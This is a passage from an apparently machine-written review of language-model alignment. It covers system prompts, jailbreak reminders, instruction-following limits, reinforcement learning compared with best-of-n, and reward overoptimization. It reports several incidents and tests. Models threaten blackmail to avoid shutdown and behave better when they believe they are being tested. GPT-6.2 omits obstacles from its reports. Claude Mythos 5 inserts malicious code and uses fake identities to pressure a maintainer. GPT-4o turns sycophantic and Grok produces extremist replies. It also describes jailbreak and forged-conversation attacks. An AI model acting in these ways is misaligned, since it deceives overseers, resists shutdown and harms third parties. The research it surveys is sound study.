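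Reasoning depends more on training. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that scores in mathematics, coding and other skills kept rising as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". According to *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), which tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a little supervised training is enough to teach the form of a solution, and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or strengthens existing ones.

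It is easy to prompt a model to refuse harmful requests, at least when they are direct. URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's safety rating from 1.57 to 4.29 out of 5, and a version with eight examples raised it to 4.97, close to the chat model's 5.00. Including a few refusals in a tuning set was less effective. Zhou and colleagues included 13 among their 1,000 examples, and their model responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 models tuned on the LIMA data gave a higher share of harmful answers than the untuned models did, with 84% for the smaller tuned model and 82% for the larger.

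Yet tuning changes how a model represents refusal more than how it represents factual knowledge. A model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a direction in its hidden states, and researchers can make it refuse more or less by moving the states along that direction. Du and colleagues found that base and tuned models had different refusal directions but very similar directions for true and false statements. The tuned model's refusal direction also worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the tuned model.

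Pretraining data may matter here too. *Base LLMs refuse too* shows that several base models already refuse some harmful requests. For LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, it reports evidence that chat tuning adds refusal mechanisms the base model lacks.

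## The case for system prompts as controls on deployed models

URIAL used a prompt to make a base model act as an assistant. Companies mostly use prompts to adjust or restrict the behavior of models they have already tuned. They do this mainly through the system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. It may describe the product, list the tools the model can use, set a tone or rule out certain subjects.

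The model receives these instructions as ordinary text. Each time a user sends a message, the application joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each part begins. The model then continues the sequence. If C is the system prompt and the x's and y's are the messages and replies so far, the k-th reply follows

π_ref(y_k | C, x₁, y₁, …, x_k)

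A system prompt stays the same length while the rest of the context grows. A 500-token system prompt makes up half of a 1,000-token context but only 1% of a 50,000-token one. Developers train models to follow the system prompt over the user when the two conflict, but models sometimes fail to. Banning a word in the system prompt only makes it less likely, whereas a decoder can set its probability to zero.

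Developers accept this weakness because a system prompt is easy to change. A new line takes effect with the next request, anyone who sees it can understand it, and deleting it undoes the change. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing those for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Claude's prompts that year included an instruction not to begin a reply by praising the user's question. Developers who build products on these models write their own system prompts, so the published prompts cover only some of the products people use.

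### Reminders against jailbreaks

A jailbreak often asks the model to play a character who has no rules. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, tried to counter this by adding text before and after the user's message. The first part told ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content, and the second repeated the point. They combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with 10 harmful requests and tested all 580 combinations five times on each of four models.

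| Model | Attacks that succeed, no reminder | Attacks that succeed, with reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 14.2% | 5.0% | 65% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.7% | 69.6% | 20% |

Vicuna's developers had put little emphasis on values when they tuned it, and the reminder helped it least. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the relevant values in training. If so, a safety prompt mainly strengthens the effect of safety training and is a poor substitute for it.

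The reminder worked best when placed both before and after the message, and worked better before it than after it. A praising tone did slightly better than a plain reminder or a warning. The reminder also worked fairly well against two attacks that included a command to ignore the surrounding instructions, but the researchers who designed the defence had written both attacks.

The reminder did much worse when attackers forged part of the conversation. In a privacy test, attackers tried to get ChatGPT to reveal email addresses from the energy company Enron. When they used a single jailbreak prompt, the reminder cut their success rate from 62.6% to 21.0%. When they first inserted a fake reply from ChatGPT accepting the jailbreak, the rate fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the fake acceptance weakens the reminder.

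The reminder made little difference on 12 ordinary language tasks. Accuracy fell most, from 72.9% to 69.0%, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, perhaps because ChatGPT more often chose the cautious answer, "neutral". The tasks don't include harmless requests that look harmful, which a safety prompt is most likely to block by mistake.

Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, found a reason to expect such mistakes. They compared models' hidden states with and without a safety prompt and found that the models could already tell harmful queries from harmless ones without it. Adding the prompt typically moved the hidden states for both kinds of query toward refusal. A safety prompt therefore works partly by making the model more cautious in general.

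The proposed remedy, DRO, treats the prompt as lists of numbers and trains them to move harmful queries toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. In tests on eight models, this made the original prompts much better at blocking harmful requests without reducing general performance. But people can no longer read the optimised prompt, and training requires access to the model's internals, so the method gives up two advantages of a system prompt.

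Newer defence studies, including *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), use reminders as a baseline. Reminders can also fail on new kinds of model. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) tested a reminder on three diffusion language models, and on one of its three sets of harmful requests the attack succeeded more often with the reminder than without it.

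### How many instructions a model can follow

Real system prompts contain many rules, and a model may follow each separately but not all of them together. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed single instructions about the form of its answer. The model always obeyed a ban on commas, but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. At its average rate across all 15 instructions, it would follow every instruction in a prompt with ten about 36% of the time, even if adding instructions made none of them harder to follow.

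*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews tests of this kind. In one test with ten instructions, a program counted 21.3% of answers as following all ten, while a language model counted 65.7%. Studies that use a model as judge may therefore greatly overstate compliance.

In another test, IFScale, 20 models had to write a business report containing up to 500 required words. When all 500 were required, the best model included 68% of them. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4o declined from early on. Most errors were omissions, and with 150 to 200 required words, models missed those late in the list most often.

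In 2026 Eliav varied the number of rules from 10 to 160 and placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message. By 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one. Placement mattered less than the number of rules, and the better position differed between models. The result is less bad than it sounds, because a model that keeps each rule 95% of the time would keep all 80 in fewer than 2% of its answers. The violations still matter in uses where a single one is serious.

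Kutomanov tested how many rules GPT-4o mini could follow, using rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. Such rules are independent and equally hard, and a program can check every replacement. Over 642,430 replacements, the model could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but the same test could compare generations.

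Instructions from real products are longer and more varied. On AgentIF, a 2025 test built from the system prompts of working agents, even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them. Models struggled most with conditional rules and tool descriptions. Training can help. On another test that Kutomanov describes, Llama 4 Maverick scored 6.7 points higher after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for meeting every requirement.

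Models may follow prohibitions more reliably than other rules. Mittal (2026) asked models to follow rules about the form of an answer while solving a second task of increasing difficulty. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% overall and by up to 50% for things the model had to do at the end of its answer, but hardly at all for things it had to avoid. This is encouraging because many safety rules are prohibitions, but a rule such as avoiding commas may be an easier test, since the model has no reason to break it.

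### Long conversations

Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test that Kutomanov summarises, models answered questions about images over 20 turns while receiving up to six lasting rules about the form of their answers. The share of rules they followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points, so part of the problem was that models had trouble finding rules scattered through the conversation.

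The number of rules in this test grew along with the conversation, so their effects are hard to tell apart. SEQUOR (2026) separates them better. Over 50 turns, accuracy fell by more than 11% on a single rule and by more than 38% on several rules at once. Replacing a rule halfway through restored the original accuracy, but accuracy then fell faster. A language model judged the answers, so the accuracy levels may be too high, but this alone would not produce a decline.

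Unlike the rules in MMMT-IF, a system prompt stays at the beginning of the context. This is an advantage because models find information at the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than in the middle. Developers can also repeat the most important rules just before each reply, which adds a few tokens. Mittal found that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%.

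### Grok and GPT-4o

Because a system prompt takes effect quickly, a bad one can also reach every user at once. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company responded by publishing the prompts, requiring review before employees could change them and setting up round-the-clock monitoring.

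On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, some of them praising Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code around the model, saying it had put old instructions back into use for about 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions to find which ones had caused the replies, and named three. One told Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending "politically correct" people, another to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that together they made Grok follow the lead of extremist posts when it should have refused.

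The two accounts differ in how well they show that the prompt change caused the behaviour. In May the behaviour appeared after the change, and the new instructions called for something close to what Grok then did. In July none of the three lines mentioned Jews or Hitler, so timing alone would have been weak evidence. Removing lines and rerunning the same model is a much better test, but xAI did not publish the results, and it had an interest in finding a fault it could fix by deleting lines. The tests also don't rule out the model as a contributing cause, since another model might have refused when given the same three lines. The July incident also shows that publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if the system uses that prompt.

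OpenAI used a system prompt to limit damage from training. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began a rollback to the earlier model that took about 24 hours.

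OpenAI said the new prompt reduced much of the harm. Little public evidence exists to check this claim, because the company replaced the faulty model with the older one so soon afterwards. OpenAI could change the prompt within hours of deciding to act, but it still thought it had to replace the weights.

### Rules for agents

When a model acts as an agent, sending emails or running code, a broken rule can do harm before anyone reads the output. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic then added direct prohibitions to the instructions, including one against using employees' personal affairs as leverage. Harmful acts became less common but did not stop.

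Anthropic ran the same scenario with and without the prohibitions, so the comparison is good evidence of their effect. It is weaker evidence of how often such behaviour would occur outside the test, because the scenario left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test.

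OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). For example, an agent might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

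A system prompt suits this kind of problem because the desired behaviour is specific, the model is capable of it, and no user is trying to prevent it. But OpenAI also offers the models to developers, who write their own instructions and would have to add similar lines. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, so an improvement measured in tests may be smaller in ordinary use.

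Telling a model about its situation can have even less effect than giving it a rule. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests with internet access and without safety filters. Its incident report, quoted by Willison (2026), lists 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and, according to Out-Law, created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

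The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person who was not part of the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When the institute asked it separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, so the attacks were not simply due to a failure to recognize the harm.

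The model may not have taken the information seriously. In a review of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Alternatively, the model may have believed the information but put the task first, which would fit the recklessness that Anthropic also found. The model was told only that the target was real, so the replay doesn't show that a direct prohibition would have failed too. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real targets.

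## The case for training the behaviour into the weights

A system prompt has to accompany every request, and a reranker or guided decoder has to run for every answer. Training takes more resources at the start, but afterwards the model needs one pass per answer and no second model. The trained behaviour also remains when the code that serves the model changes, the kind of change that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies. Later fine-tuning can still weaken it, as it does with refusals in specialised models.

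Supporters also claim that training can produce outputs that the reference model almost never produces. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because it works in small steps, and each step supplies more examples for the next. An answer that starts at 1 in 1,000 can rise to 1 in 100 and then become common.

But the first step can fail. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is above average, so the problem contributes nothing to training, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight contains a correct answer 0.8% of the time.

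### Many attempts by the base model

Researchers test the claim with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program verified as correct. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its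 trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

With many attempts, a model can also reach correct answers by luck, a weakness of pass@k that Qu mentions too. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where guessing is nearly certain to fail at least one test.

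These results concern reinforcement learning, and other kinds of training can do more. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it clearly beat its base model at every k. They left open whether larger-scale reinforcement learning would do the same.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of answers that were already likely, a sampler might achieve the same effect without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples whole answers in proportion to π_ref(y|x)^α, with α = 4. This is the tilted distribution with the model's own log-probability as the reward and β = 1/(α−1), so the method needs no reward model or checker.

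Lowering the temperature doesn't have the same effect, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 40%, and another leads to three answers with probability 20% each. With α = 2, sampling from the power distribution gives the first opening 57% of the time, since 0.4² is larger than 3·0.2². Sampling at the equivalent temperature, 0.5, gives the second opening 69% of the time.

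The sampler revises text as QAlign does, but accepts or rejects each change according to the model's own probabilities. It extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens and attempts ten revisions after each block, to avoid starting from a poor full answer. The table gives results for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. The GRPO model was trained only on mathematics. The last column gives the win rate on open-ended requests, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

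| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 7.1% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% | 5.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% | 8.6% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% | 7.6% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, but low temperature alone gave more than half of GRPO's gain on MATH500. GRPO was also a weaker baseline on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, where it barely improved mathematics and lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution with particles that run in parallel, and reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

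Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling directly with their own GRPO-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base on harder problems, and power sampling did worse.

| Test | Base, sampled | Base, greedy | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

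On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training across three models. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's earlier result comes from the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6. But even measured from their own low-temperature scores, Karan and Du recovered 61% and 70% of GRPO's gain on two Qwen models. On AIME, the sampler may not have reached its target distribution, since the solutions were long and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The test is therefore better evidence against this sampler than against the idea that training sharpens the base model.

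Zhang and colleagues also ran both models together, using the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's. On 120 AIME problems, these replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. Forcing "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. As with tuning for style, training changed few tokens, but the right replacements depended on the context. With the "Alright" opening kept, accuracy was 18.4% when the decoder used the trained model's tokens at the points of disagreement and 14.7% when it used the base model's own top tokens.

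### Longer training and better-chosen problems

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Their method, ProRL, uses a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model so that the model keeps exploring during a long run. They applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

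In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model was right 96% of the time and the base model 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a few other kinds of puzzle, the trained model still did better even with the most attempts tested. Across all tasks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never did, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved.

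*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from and divided each gain into three parts. A model can finish more often before it runs out of tokens, be right more often when it finishes, or solve problems that its base finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the cases where the reverse happened, this last part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 5 held up after further sampling or a reading of the solutions. ProRL's second version accounted for two of the five.

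The method may undercount new abilities, because it excludes problems that the base model never got right but on which it left some attempts unfinished. Counting those as unsolved would raise the ProRL model's figure to 6.7 points. But running out of tokens can look like a lack of ability. Yang selected problems on which training had helped at a limit of 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the base models scored 44% on these problems and the trained models scored 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80%.

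A model can improve on some problems while its overall pass@256 falls, because it gets worse on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success, so further training can't raise pass@256 but still narrows the range of answers. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. On these problems, the only signal is that the sampled answers are wrong, so training makes those answers less likely and leaves more probability for others.

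Cai and colleagues instead combined reinforcement learning with help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on 20 of the teacher's solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, then applied GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the gain came from the teacher, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Yang found much smaller effects in two released models that had been trained with hints or partial solutions.

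The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to partly pretrained models and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper attributes the usual narrowing to fine-tuning, which has often already trained models on solutions to the same questions. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent's best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. That is a large gain in efficiency, but the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed more than sixteen attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

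The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on right or wrong answers mostly makes models more reliable. It sometimes also gives them new solutions, especially early in training or with help from a stronger model.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so the dispute is about how rare a solution was before training. To settle it, researchers could take new problems that a trained model solves reliably and sample the base model thousands of times on each, giving it enough tokens to finish and checking its reasoning. If the base model failed all 16,384 attempts at a problem, its success rate on that problem would be below about 1 in 5,500, with 95% confidence. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with the models swapped, since each model can miss some problems by chance. If the base model failed every attempt on many problems, and the trained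 model did so on few, training would have added solutions that best-of-n could find only with thousands of draws per question.

### What reasoning tests mean for alignment

Nearly all these tests used answers that a program can check. Karan and Du's results on AlpacaEval are an exception, but their GRPO model had trained on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show how power sampling would fare against training on human preferences.

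Pass@k also assumes a perfect checker. A base model that matches a trained one at k = 256 is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer, and for helpfulness or honesty the only available checker is usually an imperfect reward model. However, preference rewards rank bad answers as well as good ones, so training still has a signal when every answer in a group is poor. This can matter a great deal, since partial credit produced a large gain in Clay and colleagues' experiment.

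Much of alignment is about making a model behave reliably rather than teaching it new behaviour. The experiments with URIAL showed that base models can already refuse a harmful request or write a polite answer. But if a model refuses 99% of the time, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Training that narrows the range of a model's outputs can lower pass@256 in mathematics, but developers want that narrowing when they need consistent refusals. It is a drawback for questions with several good answers.

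### Distilling best-of-n

Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a model to give in one sample what best-of-n would have selected. Three methods from 2024 do this: BOND, BonBon and variational best-of-n. Let F(y) again be the probability that a fresh answer from π_ref scores no higher than y. Best-of-n is close to the tilted distribution for the reward log F(y) with β = 1/(n−1), so a model that imitates it should maximise

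E_π[log F(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/(n−1)

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *InfAlign* that the 2024 methods lead to similar objectives. To estimate F(y), a program can sample answers from π_ref and find the fraction that score no higher than y. The logarithm penalises bad answers most, giving a reward of −0.1 at the 90th percentile, −0.7 at the median and −4.6 at the 1st percentile.

A perfectly distilled model has the same limit as best-of-n, but repeating the distillation removes that limit. If the original model scores no higher than y with probability F(y), then after one round with n = 4 the new model does so with probability F(y)⁴. Best-of-4 from the new model gives F(y)¹⁶, the same as best-of-16 from the original. Eleven perfect rounds would equal best-of-4,194,304, a divergence of 14.2 nats from the original, with only four draws per training prompt in each round. Reinforcement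 learning moved the larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two final models about as far. In practice each round adds errors, and flaws in the reward model would affect all eleven rounds.

### Training for the decoder that will be used

Ordinary training prepares a model to give one answer, even if the developer plans to sample several. InfAlign trains for the whole procedure instead. Let T be that procedure, such as best-of-n, and let W_T be the win rate when both the trained and the reference model use it. InfAlign maximises

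W_T(π over π_ref) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Balashankar and colleagues proved that ordinary RLHF with a transformed reward has the same solution. The new reward for an answer is the rate at which W_T would rise if the model gave that answer slightly more often:

R(x, y) = ∂W_T/∂π(y|x), evaluated at the best policy

Without any procedure, and without ties, this is F(y). With a procedure, R depends on the policy that the developer is trying to find, and computing R exactly would mean summing over all possible answers. The practical version replaces each score with its rank among the reference model's answers, applies a function chosen for the procedure, and trains on the result.

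The training method was tested with best-of-n on helpfulness and summarisation. For harmlessness, the test used worst-of-n, which represents an attacker who samples n answers and keeps the most harmful. The method improved win rates under these procedures by 3% to 8% over other training methods.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, keep the reward and change how much each sample counts in training. If a model solves a problem with probability p and will have N attempts, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. The weight in reinforcement learning is the derivative of this with respect to p, N(1−p)^(N−1). With N = 64, the weight is 34 for a problem solved 1% of the time and 0.08 for one solved 10% of the time, so training concentrates on problems that 64 attempts might still miss. For best-of-N, the weight is N·P^(N−1), where P is the probability that a sampled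 answer scores lower than the one being weighted. At N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 13.8, and one at the median has almost none.

They applied the supervised version of this weighting to Mistral-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| Weighted for 16 attempts | 14.5% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
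| Weighted for 64 attempts | 13.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

The models in this test had trained on final answers without working, so some of the extra successes may be lucky guesses. Weighting for a majority vote helped less, raising accuracy with 16 votes from 23.6% to 25.9%, with a standard error of about 2 points on each figure. This kind of training also loses some of the independence from serving code that is a reason to train the behaviour in. A model weighted for 64 attempts does slightly worse than an ordinary one if the application samples only once.

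## How far a flawed reward model can be trusted

Every method that optimises a reward model risks reward hacking if it optimises too strongly. Researchers have measured where true quality begins to fall, but they disagree about whether the decline makes best-of-n a poor method.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the decline precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked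 the gold score.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gain in gold score followed two simple laws:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. A larger a makes the gain rise faster at first, and a larger b makes it start to fall sooner. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n, where it equals a²/(4b), and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

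If best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, for example, then d = 2 and n is about 147. The table shows the curve for a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen to put the peak there. Gain is measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so drawing 16 or 1,000 samples instead of 147 loses only 5% to 10% of the gain. The entire gain is lost at about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000.

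Larger proxies had a smaller b and higher peaks. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. When Gao and colleagues optimised a 6-billion-parameter model instead, it gained less because it started from a higher score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score. That does not make it worse, since a model can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score than best-of-n at first, but its gold score peaked higher. This favours training, whereas the earlier WebGPT results favoured selection. Adding a KL penalty during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues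 warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the scores cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, selection delivers half the improvement that the proxy predicts, but it never makes the answers worse.

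Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Strong selection finds such responses, and the patterns the reward model learned may no longer hold for them. For example, if longer responses were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

Collecting new comparisons during optimisation should therefore help, because the reward model then learns about the optimised model's current responses. If a and b stay the same in every round, the law for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gain. At the original peak, where the gain is b·d, four rounds would multiply the gain by 2.4. Gao and colleagues left this prediction for others to test.

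Their experiment may also understate the problem. The gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. Human labellers also sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and a gold model cannot reproduce that kind of error.

### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that with M comparisons and a limit of K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M).

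They derive the law from a simple model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is about σ·√(2·log N) above the average. Moving K nats from the reference model is worth at most about as much as choosing the best of e^K responses, which limits the gain to σ·√(2K). The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and reveal nothing about any others. If a share p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed

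σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM))

The KL divergence should therefore grow as log(pM). Best-of-n moves the model by about log n − 1 nats, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons, M, can roughly double the number of samples, n. But the improvement is slow, since √(log M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, trained on labels without noise, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M for 99.0%, √M for 80.3% and M for 57.1%. The peak clearly grew slowly with M, but the advantage of √(log M) over log M was statistically significant only for larger proxies trained without label noise. Reweighting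 the samples by the tilted distribution gave similar results.

The good fit supports the formula more than the explanation behind it. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, but the proxies had to score responses to prompts that were not in their training data. Training length also increased with the amount of data, from one update for 600 comparisons to 500 for 300,000. An earlier check by Gao and colleagues suggests that the amount of data matters more than the length of training. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it considerably. Aouad and colleagues leave it to future work to run tests with human preferences and with models whose weights are trained against the proxy.

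### Why best-of-n can lose expected reward

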